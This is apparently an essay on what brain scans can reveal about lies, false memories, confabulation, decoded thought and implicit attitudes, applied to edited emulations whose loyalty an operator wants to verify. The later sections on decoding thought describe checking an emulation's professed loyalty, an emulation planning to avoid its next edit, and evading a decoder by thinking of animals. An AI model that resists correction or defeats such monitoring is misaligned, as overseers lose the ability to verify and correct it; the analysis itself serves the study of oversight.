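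Rakoff agrees that the rules can exclude good evidence. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, scientists working secretly for the FBI developed a new way to trace the spores, which led them to a government researcher, who killed himself before trial. Rakoff believes that neither Frye nor Daubert would have allowed the evidence but that a court should have heard it. However, he doubts that Schauer's approach would keep worthless science away from juries as well as Daubert has.

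Lie detection is a harder case than the anthrax example because nobody can check a method against real denials in the way scientists could check theirs on spores of known origin. Schauer's argument holds only if a scan is more accurate than a juror's impression in the case at hand, and his figure of 60 per cent is an estimate, not a measured error rate for defendants.

Another objection to admitting weak tests is that jurors will trust them too much, though Kraft and Giordano cite researchers who found little evidence that brain data have this effect. Cross-examination also can't reveal failed tests that the defence has never disclosed. Judges could reduce that problem by requiring both sides to agree on the questions and disclose every scan. PBS's *Could brain scans determine guilt or innocence in court* quotes Langleben, whose research No Lie MRI used, as saying that a lie test should be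 "an aid to conviction or acquittal, not the decider". To weigh such a test sensibly, jurors would still need to know how often it is wrong about people on trial.

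## True memories, false memories and sincere errors

Even a perfect lie detector would pass a witness who is honest but wrong, because it shows only what she believes at the time of the test. Suppose a witness tells the police that a red van stood outside a shop on the night of a burglary. She may have seen it there. She may know there was no van and be lying to protect her brother. She may have seen a red van in another street that evening and now wrongly remember it outside the shop. Or she may have no memory of the street and believe the van was there because a mistaken neighbour told her so.

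| Case | Was there a van? | Does she believe it? | Does she seem to remember it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lie | No | No | No |
| False memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| False belief without a memory | No | Yes | No |

Her statement is sincere if she believes it, and true if the van was there. A test that responded only to belief would separate the lie from the other three cases but not distinguish those three from each other. A test that also responded to the experience of remembering could pick out the false belief that doesn't come with a memory. The true report and the false memory are the hardest to tell apart, because the witness's state of mind may be the same in both.

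### Felt and actual familiarity

Rissman, Greely and Wagner (2010), in *Detecting individual memories through the neural decoding of memory states*, looked for a difference between the last two. Sixteen volunteers studied 210 faces for four seconds each. About an hour later they saw 400 faces in an fMRI scanner, half old and half new. For each face they reported whether they recollected some detail of having studied it, were highly confident or less confident that they had studied it, or were less confident or highly confident that it was new. They were right 71 per cent of the time.

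When the volunteers answered correctly, a decoder distinguished faces they had seen before from new ones with an area under the curve of 0.83. Rissman and Murphy give its accuracy as 83 per cent, but it was right 76 per cent of the time when it had to label every face. On these trials, the volunteers had seen every face they thought they had seen, so the result does not show whether the decoder responded to their sense of having seen a face or to whether they had seen it.

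The volunteers' mistakes allowed the researchers to separate whether a face felt old from whether the volunteer had studied it. The decoder distinguished faces that felt old from faces that felt new with an area under the curve of 0.75 when all the faces were old, and 0.70 when all were new. The researchers then took faces that had all received the same answer and tried to decode which ones the volunteers had studied. The area under the curve was 0.59 for faces that felt old and 0.51, no better than guessing, for faces that felt new. Rissman and colleagues suspected that even the 0.59 might reflect small differences in how the faces felt.

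The contrast is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. Volunteers made few confident mistakes, so the researchers could compare old and new faces only when the volunteers were unsure. The area under the curve for decoding felt familiarity also fell, to 0.67 for old faces and 0.66 for new ones, when the researchers used only unsure answers. Some of those answers must have been guesses, and a lucky guess about an old face may involve no memory that a decoder could find. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen with a confident false memory like the witness's.

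In a later study of richer memories, volunteers wore a camera around their necks for three weeks and then judged whether sequences of photographs came from their own lives. Rissman and Murphy report that a decoder distinguished recognised events from correctly rejected ones 91 per cent of the time. But the volunteers made so few false identifications that the researchers could not test whether true and false memories differed.

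### Traces of sensory detail

When a witness remembers a van she actually saw, the visual parts of her brain might respond more than they would if the memory came from a suggestion, because the true memory began with seeing the van. Psychologists call this the sensory reactivation hypothesis.

Slotnick and Schacter (2004), in *A sensory signature that distinguishes true from false memories*, tested for this signature with abstract shapes, which are hard to memorise as words. Twelve volunteers studied sets of similar shapes. In the scanner, they saw some of the same shapes, some new shapes that closely resembled them, and some unrelated ones. The volunteers called 64 per cent of the studied shapes old, but also 56 per cent of the lookalikes and 26 per cent of the unrelated shapes.

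Later visual areas responded similarly when volunteers recognised a studied shape and when they wrongly recognised a lookalike. Early visual areas, which receive information from the eyes first, responded more strongly to the studied shapes. In this experiment and a second one with 12 other people, the early areas were also active when volunteers called a studied shape new. Slotnick and Schacter concluded that the early response is probably a form of implicit memory, in which past experience changes processing without the person being aware of it. If the volunteers had been able to use this response, they should have rejected most of the lookalikes.

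Some studies suggest that true and false memories differ, on average, in the brain activity they produce, so an examiner might learn something from a person's brain that the person can't report. Cabeza, Rao and colleagues (2001), in *An event-related functional MRI study of veridical and illusory recognition memory*, had volunteers watch a video of two people reading word lists. The hippocampus responded similarly to words from the lists and to closely related words that nobody had read out, but the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus responded more to the words from the lists. Okado and Stark (2003), in *Neural processing associated with true and false memory retrieval*, compared pictures that volunteers had seen with pictures they had only imagined but later claimed to have seen. The true memories produced more activity in visual areas and the parahippocampal gyrus.

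Brain activity may differ between true and false memories even when people are confident in both. MindBlog (2007) quotes a study that found more activity in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, during confident true recognition, and more in frontal and parietal areas during confident false recognition. According to Neuroscience News' *Hidden in the Hippocampus are the Neural Secrets Behind False Memories*, electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients also recorded different electrical signals in the hippocampus just before a correct recall than just before a false one.

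### Predicting which errors people will make

Researchers most commonly produce false memories in the laboratory with the Deese–Roediger–McDermott procedure. Volunteers study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "pillow", and many later remember "sleep", which was not on it. Toglia, Schmuller and colleagues (2022), in *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception*, put the rate of false recall at about 50 per cent and the rate of false recognition at nearly 80 per cent.

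In 2016 Martin Chadwick and his colleagues used fMRI to study why some lists produce more false memories than others. They measured how much the activity patterns for a list's words overlapped with the pattern for the missing word. According to the review *False memories in forensic psychology*, the overlap predicted false memories only in the left temporal pole, the front end of the temporal lobe, which helps to represent what words mean. They also found that these patterns varied from person to person and helped to predict each person's particular errors. The review cites three studies in which researchers passed a weak current through the scalp over this region and changed the rate of false memories, which suggests that the region helps to cause them.

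An examiner can infer from these patterns that a person is likely to remember "sleep" whether or not it was on the list, but she can't determine from them whether it was. "Sleep" and "bed" are close in meaning, so the overlap would also be there if the memory were true.

### From average differences to a single memory

The decoding result for faces that felt old shows that a real difference between true and false memories can be of little use for judging a single memory. If the decoder's scores for old and new faces follow bell curves of the same width, an area under the curve of 0.59 means that their averages are about 0.32 standard deviations apart. With n memories of each kind, a gap of d standard deviations would give a test statistic of d√(n/2). That is 1.6 for 50 memories of each kind, which is not significant, and about 5.5 for twelve people with 50 of each, which is highly significant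 if the memories can be treated as independent. For a single memory, the best threshold would be right about 56 per cent of the time. If other evidence made it 80 per cent likely that a witness's memory was true, a favourable result would raise that to about 84 per cent.

In the experiment on shapes, each volunteer provided about 60 true recognitions and 52 false ones, but the witness has only one memory of one van. An examiner could show her a photograph of the van many times and average the responses, but each showing would give her a new and genuine memory of the photograph. Rissman and Murphy describe an experiment with wearable cameras in which researchers could detect from brain activity whether volunteers had been shown a photograph the day before, even if it did not come from their own lives.

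The direction of the sensory difference also depends on the material. Repeated exposure to familiar objects usually reduces the brain's response, but in the experiment on shapes it increased it. Rissman and colleagues still found the usual reduction in visual areas, on average, in the male-or-female task, even though their decoder failed on that task. An examiner would need to know which direction to expect for a van the witness glimpsed at night, and nobody has measured that.

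A false memory can also contain genuine sensory detail from another event. The witness with the false memory did see a red van, but in another street. Her visual areas may respond to a picture of it as if she had seen it outside the shop. *The Anterior Prefrontal Cortex and the Hippocampus Are Negatively Correlated* describes an experiment in which volunteers tried to recall which side of a screen a shape had appeared on. The same parts of the hippocampus were active whether they were right or wrong. The proposed explanation is that the hippocampus links an item to a context in both cases, but to the wrong context in a false memory.

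More detailed recordings will help to show what a person is remembering, which is a different question from whether the memory is true. Ding, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep*, trained models on the activity of single neurons recorded while patients with implanted electrodes watched a TV episode once. The models then predicted when the patients recalled particular people or places. A similar model might show that the witness is thinking of a red van, but she would be thinking of one whether her memory was true or false.

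### Honest mistakes and lies

*Neural Correlates of True Memory, False Memory, and Deception* (Abe, Okuda and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment that combined all three. Volunteers heard lists of related words and later judged whether words were old or new. The researchers told them to lie about half of the old words and half of the unrelated new words. A volunteer could therefore say "I know" to a word she had never heard either because she was lying or because she falsely remembered it.

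Lying produced more activity in the prefrontal cortex, as in earlier research on deception. Pretending to know a word produced more left prefrontal activity than falsely recognising one, while false recognition produced more activity in the front of the right hippocampus. Activity also differed between true and false recognition where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet, in areas that probably process spoken words. Abe and colleagues concluded that fMRI can detect a difference between deception and false memory.

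Some of the difference between the false memories and the lies may come from the words rather than the volunteers' honesty, because the false memories were of words related to the lists, while the lies about knowing a word were about unrelated ones. The volunteers also lied on instruction, and the results are averages that do not show how often a decoder would correctly classify a single answer.

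Toglia and colleagues avoided the first problem by having volunteers lie about the same kind of related word that produces false memories. They measured prefrontal activity by using near-infrared light to track blood oxygen through the skull. True and false memories activated many of the same areas, but false memories and lies both produced more activity than true memories. A test that looked for raised prefrontal activity in this experiment would have tended to flag honest mistakes as well as lies.

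Research on false memory alone suggests the same risk. *Disentangling False Memories* (2025) cites Kurkela and Dennis's meta-analysis of 28 fMRI studies, which used the method that other researchers had applied to lying. Toglia and colleagues say that meta-analyses link false memory to frontal, temporal and parietal areas, above all the upper frontal lobe. *Dynamics of working memory process revealed by independent component analysis* (2023) adds the insula. The meta-analysis of lying also found frontal and parietal areas and the insula. In the experiment on shapes, the insula and part of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex were more active for false recognition than for true recognition, although nobody was lying.

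An honest witness with a false memory may fail a lie test if the test responds to mental effort. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience suggests instead that a statement based on a faulty memory may not trigger any brain activity linked with deception. Both could happen, since some false memories come easily and others take effort to recall.

### Beliefs without memories

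People often believe things without remembering how they learned them. In the illusory truth effect, people rate a statement as more likely to be true because they have seen it before. *fMRI Evidence for the Role of Recollection in Suppressing Misattribution Errors* describes an experiment in which volunteers read unfamiliar statements marked as true or false and later judged whether they were true. They were better at avoiding the effect when areas involved in recollection, including the hippocampus, had been more active during reading. Without recollection, a false statement could feel true because it was familiar.

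Brain data can distinguish remembering something from only feeling sure of it, at least in cooperative volunteers. Rissman and colleagues distinguished faces that people recollected seeing from faces they confidently recognised without recollection, with an area under the curve of 0.79. An examiner might use a similar decoder to check whether a witness remembers an event or is relying on someone else's account. It is harder to tell how a person came to know something. Rissman and Murphy describe a mock crime in which some volunteers stole money and a disc, others planned the theft without carrying it out, and others only read about some of the details. A decoder could detect that people knew the details but could not reliably tell the three groups apart.

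In a 2008 study of belief, the neuroscientist Sam Harris, with Sameer Sheth and Mark Cohen, scanned 14 adults while they judged statements true, false or undecidable. The statements covered subjects including mathematics, geography, religion, ethics and the volunteers' own lives. Statements the volunteers accepted produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex than statements they rejected. Rejected statements produced more activity in areas including the anterior insula.

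If this difference proved reliable for single statements, it could help identify the liar in the van example, because she rejects the statement and the other three witnesses accept it. It would not distinguish true beliefs from false ones. The volunteers also had no reason to hide their opinions, and the researchers relied on their answers to label the scans. To test whether the signal follows what people believe or what they say, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with volunteers who lie in some of their answers.

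### Confabulation

Some patients with brain damage report events that never happened, without meaning to deceive anyone. Neurologists call this confabulation. One cause is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and nearby areas after a blood vessel bursts at the front of the brain. The neurologist Armin Schnider described a patient who insisted on leaving hospital to feed her baby, although her child was over 30 years old. She tried to act on the belief, which is good evidence that she held it.

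Confabulation also complicates the interpretation of Harris's results. Many patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex believe things too readily. If activity there were what makes a person accept a statement, the damage should leave them unable to believe things. The region may instead help to evaluate memories and ideas, and this evaluation may happen to be more active when healthy people accept a statement.

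People can also confabulate about their reasons. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a picture of a chicken's claw to the left half of one such patient's brain, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene to the right half. With his left hand, which the right half controlled, he chose a picture of a shovel. When they asked why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He had no access to the real reason and gave a plausible one that he apparently believed.

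### Implanted memories and convictions

Experimenters have created false memories in mice by acting directly on their brains. In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology labelled the hippocampal neurons that were active while mice explored a box. They then put the mice in a different box and used light to reactivate those neurons while giving the mice electric shocks. When the mice returned to the first box, where they had never been shocked, they froze in fear. Recalling the false memory engaged brain areas similar to those engaged by a natural fear memory.

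Police questioning can sometimes create false memories too. Toglia and colleagues describe internalised false confessions, in which an innocent suspect comes to believe she is guilty after repeated accusations and misleading information, and forms false memories that support this belief. A perfect lie detector would classify her confession as sincere, even though it is false.

An operator might similarly add a memory of the van to an emulated witness. A crude edit might leave detectable gaps, for example if it altered her hippocampus but not the early visual areas that normally carry a trace of what a person has seen. But if the operator made her entire state what it would have been had she seen the van, no test of her present state alone could distinguish the implanted memory from a real one, however detailed the recordings. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a street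 camera, a backup from before the edit, or the operator's record of the edit.

The same reasoning applies to convictions. If an edit makes a woman believe that she is loyal to the operator, and she says so, she isn't hiding anything. Tests for lying, concealed knowledge or mental conflict would have nothing to detect, and it would be correct to pass her as sincere. A pass would not show whether the conviction is really her own or whether it is accurate, since people can be wrong about their own loyalties.

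If an edit instead changed only her words, she would still believe that she was not loyal, and a good enough test of belief could find the mismatch. An intermediate edit might change what she chooses without changing what she believes about herself. Asked why she now always sides with the operator, she might, like Gazzaniga's patient, give a sensible-sounding reason that had nothing to do with the edit. She would be telling the truth as she saw it, so her explanation would pass a sincerity test.

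## Decoding the content of thought from brain scans

Lie tests and memory tests measure a person's response to something an examiner chooses to say or show. Some researchers instead try to turn brain activity into continuous text, which might let an examiner follow a person's thoughts without asking her anything. This could help when an edited emulation sincerely gives the wrong reason for her choices, because a record of her thoughts at the time might contradict her explanation. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) built the best-known decoder of this kind, described in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*.

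### How the decoder turns scans into sentences

Tang and colleagues had three volunteers each listen to about 16 hours of spoken stories in an fMRI scanner. Blood flow responds slowly, so each fMRI reading mixes the responses to 20 words or more and can't pick out single words. The researchers therefore built a model that predicts the brain's response to a given text, then searched for the text whose predicted response best matched the scan.

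To make the predictions, a language model converts each word, together with the few words before it, into a list of numbers. Words that mean similar things in context get similar lists. If x stands for the numbers for the words heard over the last several seconds, the predicted readings for all the voxels are

r̂ = Wx

Tang and colleagues fitted the weights W separately for each person, using the 16 hours of scans. They kept the 10,000 voxels that the model predicted best.

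To decode a new recording, the computer keeps a set of candidate texts. A language model, a small early version of GPT, lists plausible next words for each candidate, much as a phone suggests the next word of a message. The computer then predicts the brain's response to each extended candidate and compares it with the actual readings, r:

score = −½ (r − r̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − r̂)

Here r − r̂ is the list of prediction errors. Σ describes how noisy each voxel is and how strongly its errors correlate with those of other voxels, so an error in a noisy voxel lowers the score less. The computer keeps the candidates with the highest scores and repeats the process. To determine when to add a word, a separate model estimates from the scans when words occurred.

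The search can only return text that is plausible under the language model. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on Reddit comments and autobiographical stories, which may be why so much of the decoded text consists of first-person accounts of girlfriends, drinking and the police.

### Heard stories, imagined stories and silent films

The researchers tested the decoder on a story that was not in its training data, about a woman who jumps out of a car to escape her violent boyfriend and shares cigarettes with a stranger. The decoded text had a word error rate of 92 to 94 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for text that the language model generated without brain data. The word error rate is the number of words someone would have to replace, add or delete to correct the text, divided by the number of words in the original.

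The decoder did better at meaning than at exact wording. On a measure that gives credit for similar meanings, its output scored about 0.81. Text generated without brain data scored 0.79, and the original story scored 0.88 after translation into Chinese and back. The decoder therefore covered about a fifth of the distance between those two scores. The gain was small but consistent: the decoded words resembled the real ones more than chance would predict at 72 to 82 per cent of the time points. People who read only the decoded text did better than chance on nine of 16 questions about the story.

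The volunteers also silently told themselves five one-minute stories. Although the decoder had been trained only on heard speech, each text it produced matched the right story better than the other four. When the volunteers watched short animated films without speech, the decoded text resembled an audio description written for blind viewers more than chance would predict. These results suggest that the decoder relies on representations of meaning shared by hearing, imagining and watching.

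The following examples show how close the output came at its best and how far it could stray.

| Condition | Words in the story | Decoded text |
|---|---|---|
| Heard | "i don't have my driver's license yet" | "she has not even started to learn to drive yet" |
| Heard | "she has no shoes on and she's crying" | "a woman in a white dress who was very clearly not human" |
| Imagined | "hoping i had somehow missed my wife's call" | "maybe she would come to me and say she misses me" |
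| Imagined | "i saw him coming down the hill on his skateboard" | "he was always trying to help people but never getting anywhere" |

The first example has the right idea but the wrong person. In the third, the narrator's wife has left him and he hopes she will come back, but a few words later in the decoded text he finds her dead. The invented parts are as fluent as the accurate ones, so the two can't be told apart from the output alone.

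### Decoding without cooperation

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the decoder would work on someone who did not cooperate. They trained decoders on other volunteers' scans, after lining up the brains by their anatomy, and the output was barely better than chance. People differ in which patches of cortex respond to which meanings, so a decoder needs some way to match one person's brain responses to another's.

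In another experiment, the volunteers tried to resist decoding. While a story played, they counted by sevens, named and pictured animals, or silently told themselves a different story. Naming animals and telling another story both lowered accuracy in every brain region the researchers decoded from. When two stories played at once, the decoded text followed the one the volunteer was attending to.

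Unlike countermeasures in a lie test, this resistance changed the volunteers' thoughts, which the decoder was meant to detect. If a volunteer pictures animals and the decoded text is about animals, the decoder is working properly, but an examiner still learns nothing about what the volunteer wanted to keep private.

Tang and colleagues concluded that a decoder needed the subject's cooperation both in training and in use. Later work has weakened the claim about training. Huth and Tang (2025), in *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, trained decoders on several people and transferred them to a new person with functional alignment, a learned mapping from one brain's activity patterns to another's. The new person spent roughly an hour in the scanner. Even when she only watched silent films during that time, the decoded text was related in meaning to the stories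 she heard later.

The purpose was medical. People who lose their speech after a stroke often have trouble understanding speech as well, so they cannot easily listen to stories for 16 hours. The change matters for privacy because someone who agreed to watch cartoons in a scanner might not realise that the recordings could help to decode her thoughts. She would still have to watch them without moving, and she could later think about something else while an examiner tried to decode her thoughts.

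### Decoding across languages

In October 2026, Guo, Hu and colleagues extended this kind of transfer to people who speak different languages. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* used scans of 227 people who had listened to Chinese, English or French. The output of a decoder trained on listeners of one language and tested on listeners of another was better than text generated without brain data in all six pairings of training and test language. An earlier framework by Wang (2025) had covered 159 people and four languages.

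A decoder trained on Chinese listeners was also tested on a separate group of native French speakers, who heard passages in French or English. It ranked 12 candidate passages by how well they matched each person's brain activity, and did this better than an untrained network. The task is easier than writing out what a person heard, because the correct passage is among the 12.

Guo and colleagues attribute the transfer to how the brain arranges meanings. The response to a given story event differed between people, but the distances between responses to different events were similar across people. If two events produced very different patterns in Chinese listeners, they tended to do so in French listeners too. This agreement was weakest in areas that handle sensation and movement and grew stronger towards areas that combine information from many sources. Decoding transferred better between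 languages when it used the areas with the strongest agreement.

Their decoder outperformed the 2023 design on every measure and dataset. But each person in their largest dataset heard only a single audiobook, which takes much less than 16 hours, and this favours a method that pools data from many people. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that researchers gain more by collecting many hours from each person than by scanning more people. That study had only eight participants, with 13.5 hours of data each, so its conclusion may not hold for larger groups. These results suggest that a decoder trained on strangers can recover some of the topic of what a person hears, but that close transcription will still require a lot of data from that person.

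### Fluent text without brain data

A language model can write convincing sentences without any brain data, so when a decoder includes one, researchers have to check how much the brain data contribute. In *The Capacity of Thought*, Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) connected fMRI readings directly to a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.2 with about one billion parameters. They kept the language model's weights fixed and trained only the parts that connected it to the scans.

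In one test, the system had to choose the next word of a story from 100 options. It picked the right one 42.86 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent for random guessing. When the researchers replaced all the brain data with zeros, the score stayed at about 43 per cent. The system also received a few of the preceding words, which the language model could use to guess the next one. The system placed the right word among its top ten choices 54.29 per cent of the time. The scores of 42.86 and 54.29 per cent match 15 and 19 correct answers out of 35, so the test may have been very small.

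The system's output also looked much the same with and without brain data. It predicted one word for every two seconds of scanning, and in both cases favoured common words such as "and". Suvakovic and colleagues do not think it ignored the brain data entirely, because the data made its results slightly worse. They suspect it had too little training data to learn a useful connection.

This control does not discredit the 2023 decoder, which uses brain data differently. Tang and colleagues found that its output was slightly better than text generated without brain data. Suvakovic and colleagues also ran an improved version of that decoder. On whole stories, it scored about five times higher than their direct system on a measure of word overlap, although the comparison is rough because the two systems produced text so differently. Their result does show that a high score against random guessing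 is not enough, because a language model is a much stronger baseline.

### Describing what someone sees or remembers

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) decoded brain activity into English sentences describing what people were watching. Six volunteers watched video clips in the scanner. For each clip, a language model converted written captions into a list of numbers representing their meaning, and a decoder learned to predict these numbers from weighted sums of brain activity.

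To describe a new clip, Horikawa's method starts from a meaningless placeholder. A second language model replaces or inserts words, and the method keeps the versions whose numbers come closest to those decoded from the brain. After 100 rounds, the text has usually become a coherent description. When Horikawa compared each description with captions for 100 videos, the closest match was the right video's caption about half the time.

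That figure is close to the 43 per cent from the zeroed-data test, but it is better evidence of decoding because Suvakovic's system could predict the next word from the previous ones, whereas Horikawa's search gets its information about the clip only from brain activity. Horikawa also tested whether the language model had made up the relations between things in a scene, such as who was chasing whom. Shuffling the words of the descriptions made them fit the brain data less well. When he trained the decoders on captions with scrambled word order, the output was incoherent, though it still contained relevant words. If the language model had supplied the structure by itself, the output should have remained coherent.

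The method also worked when the volunteers recalled the videos from memory, and it could produce descriptions without using activity in the brain's main language areas. It may therefore be able to describe thoughts that a person has not put into words. But the volunteers recalled known videos on request, and Horikawa averaged the brain activity from five repetitions of each, whereas an ordinary thought occurs once, at an unknown time.

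### Inner speech from implants

Electrodes inside the brain give much better results than scanners, at least for words. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with severe paralysis of speech who had electrodes in the motor cortex, the area that controls movement. Three of them silently spoke sentences the researchers gave them, while a decoder turned the recordings into text in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14, 24 and 33 per cent. For the two participants who tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the rates ranged from 26 to 54 per cent.

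In the motor cortex, inner speech looked like a weaker version of attempted speech. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode inner speech better than chance, so a device meant to help someone talk might also pick up private thoughts. Kunz and colleagues tested this with tasks that people tend to solve by talking to themselves. One participant had to remember a sequence of three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. The researchers could decode the directions while she waited, probably because she was repeating words like "up, right, up" in her head. They could not when she had to remember only one arrow or a line drawing.

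In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen. A decoder that could output only numbers, and decoded each one independently of the last, produced numbers that rose as the count went on. This is good evidence of spontaneous inner speech, because the decoder had no built-in preference for counting upwards.

The results for open-ended thought were much worse. When participants thought about topics such as a favourite quotation from a film, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but the sentences were "largely gibberish with occasional plausible phrases". Kunz and colleagues did not publish these sentences because they could not tell how well they represented the participants' thoughts, for which the only ground truth is the participants' own reports.

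It is also hard to tell when to start decoding inner speech, because someone who thinks in words does not visibly begin or end a sentence. *The current status of foundation models in decoding inner speech* gives this as one reason why nobody has decoded inner speech continuously from outside the skull. Another is that recordings from scanners and scalp electrodes are too coarse to capture the rapid signals involved in forming speech sounds.

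Kunz and colleagues also showed how to protect users of such implants. The overall level of activity in the motor cortex differs between attempted and inner speech, so they could train a decoder to ignore inner speech. For people who prefer to communicate by inner speech, they built a system that decodes it only after the user thinks of a chosen keyword. Whoever controls the decoder could leave out both safeguards, so they would not protect an emulation from an operator who wanted to read its private thoughts.

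### Speech meant for others

Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, distinguish two strategies for decoding language. Motor decoding uses the signals that direct the lips, tongue and larynx. Semantic decoding uses the widespread brain activity that represents meaning, as the 2023 decoder does. In their example, a person who speaks English and Chinese should have similar activity in the semantic network for the concept of a woman in both languages, but her motor cortex activity differs because saying the word requires different movements in each language.

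They see communicative intent as the ethical difference between the two methods. Strong motor signals usually mean that a person is trying to say something. Semantic activity occurs whether she is talking, watching a film or thinking privately, so a semantic decoder is more likely to reveal something she wants to keep to herself. They acknowledge that the findings on inner speech in the motor cortex blur this distinction. They also oppose banning semantic decoding, because some people have lost the motor cortex that motor decoding relies on.

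Decoders that depend on a person's intent to communicate have a drawback for lie detection. Someone about to lie plans the movements that will produce the lie, so a perfect motor decoder would transcribe the lie word for word. Semantic decoding might pick up thoughts that conflict with what the person says, but it currently recovers only the rough gist of them and can't distinguish a thought the person accepts from one they are considering or remembering.

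In the commentary *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, Ienca (2026) distinguishes two kinds of information that brain data can expose. Narrow mental privacy concerns current mental states, such as what a person is thinking, feeling or intending. Broad mental privacy concerns statistical inferences about traits, risks and dispositions. For example, an EEG pattern might indicate a high risk of depression without revealing a single thought. Ienca would require informed consent for decoding thoughts, and for inferences about traits he would add strict limits on how the data may be used.

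He also points out that every thought decoder depends on a model that has learned which brain activity tends to accompany which content, so its output is an interpretation. He compares it to reading unfamiliar handwriting. Reading a private diary also involves interpretation, but it can still violate the writer's privacy. A reader who misunderstands the diary may also blame the writer for something she never wrote.

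### Decoded thought as evidence of values

Values are closer to Ienca's traits and dispositions than to passing thoughts. A woman who loves her children may go all morning without thinking about them, so even a decoder's perfect transcript of her thoughts that morning might not show her love for them. A person may also think about a value without holding it, as a historian does when trying to understand a fanatic.

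The test story illustrates this problem. Near the end, the narrator speaks fondly of cigarettes and tells people who have never smoked that "you don't know how great they can be". The decoded text for one volunteer at that moment is about alcohol, and includes the phrase "it's a wonderful drug that gives you an edge". An examiner who did not know that the volunteer was listening to a story might conclude that she liked to drink, when any affection the decoder picked up was the narrator's.

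The other two volunteers heard the same words. For one, the decoder produced a fond memory of being with a woman. For the other, it produced a warning about addiction: "if she got addicted to that stuff it made her want to do drugs". Two of the three texts kept the subject of addictive substances, but only one of those two was favourable. In a study of values, whether a person is for or against something matters more than the topic.

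Decoders based on meaning may be especially prone to this mistake. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* describes a decoder whose five best guesses for "night" were "night", "evening", "hour", "week" and "bed". The wrong guesses are sensible because those words appear in similar contexts to "night". But "loyal" and "disloyal" also appear in similar contexts, so a decoder could make an error that is small on its scale of meaning but gives the opposite of the person's attitude.

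The language model can add attitudes that are not in the brain data. If people in its training text usually speak warmly about their families, it will tend to produce warm sentences whenever the topic is family. An operator who decodes a declaration of loyalty from an emulation should run the decoder again with the brain data set to zero, and also on emulations known to be indifferent. If similar declarations appear, the original is not evidence of loyalty.

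Decoded thought could be more useful for finding signs of insincerity. If an emulation says she is loyal but the decoder repeatedly picks up plans to avoid the next edit, that would be a reason to doubt her, although she might be imagining the plans or worrying that someone else had them. Suppose a decoder finds such plans in 30 of every 100 disloyal subjects and 5 of every 100 loyal ones. Finding them multiplies the odds of disloyalty by 30 ÷ 5, or 6. Finding none multiplies the odds by 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74, which is little reassurance. It is even less reassuring if the subject knows about the decoder, because she could silently name animals to block it, as Tang's volunteers did.

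## Implicit attitudes and their neural correlates

Thought decoders are better at identifying the topic of a thought than whether the thinker is for or against it. Psychologists also study what people are for and against through implicit attitudes, which are evaluations that researchers infer from indirect measures, such as how fast a person responds, rather than from what people say. Most of this research concerns attitudes to social groups, where people may be unwilling to admit to a bias.

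In *Implicit Social Cognition*, Greenwald and Lai (2020) use "implicit" to mean only "indirectly measured", not necessarily unconscious. They describe an experiment by Adam Hahn and colleagues in which people predicted their results on five tests of implicit attitudes before taking them. The predictions were accurate enough to suggest that participants had some awareness of what the tests measured.

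### Three readings of a biased score

Suppose a woman says she regards Black and White people equally, but on a test she is faster at pairing good words with White faces than with Black faces. Some psychologists would say the test has found her real attitude, which she conceals or does not know about. In the critical newsletter post *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle*, Inzlicht recalls that researchers called such tests "bona fide pipelines" because they seemed to bypass self-report.

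Some researchers say that the Implicit Association Test measures associations that the person taking it need not endorse. Most people who hear "salt" think of "pepper" without having any opinion about whether the two belong together. Similarly, someone who has often seen Black people portrayed as criminals may link the two ideas while rejecting the stereotype. Michael Olson and Russell Fazio tried to reduce the influence of such associations by changing the test's labels from "pleasant" and "unpleasant" to "I like" and "I don't like".

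Brian Nosek and Jeffrey Hansen tested whether Implicit Association Test scores reflect what people think others believe, with more than 100,000 people and 95 topics. Scores followed people's own reported attitudes more closely than their estimates of what most people or their culture thought. This counts against the idea that the test measures only what people know of others' opinions. It does not show that people endorse the associations, which Nosek and Hansen thought most plausibly came from culture.

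A third reading is that the score mostly reflects the situation a person is in. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg defend this view in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* (2021). Keith Payne and colleagues had found that the average scores of White respondents in each US state were very stable over ten years, although one person's score can change a great deal from one test to the next. This could happen if conditions in a state stay much the same while the people they affect at any moment change. Critics replied that some differences between individuals are reliable, and Greenwald and Lai note that Payne's group had not yet found a way to identify which situations produce the bias.

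### The Implicit Association Test

The most widely used measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. A person sorts faces and words as fast as she can by pressing a left or right key. The test assumes that she will be faster when two things she associates share a key. *The individual-level precision of implicit measures* (Cummins and Hussey, 2025) describes a standard version with seven blocks of trials. The table shows how a race version would work, with invented average response times in milliseconds.

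| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | White faces | Black faces | Not scored |
| 2 | 20 | Good words | Bad words | Not scored |
| 3 | 20 | White faces, good words | Black faces, bad words | 800 |
| 4 | 40 | White faces, good words | Black faces, bad words | 700 |
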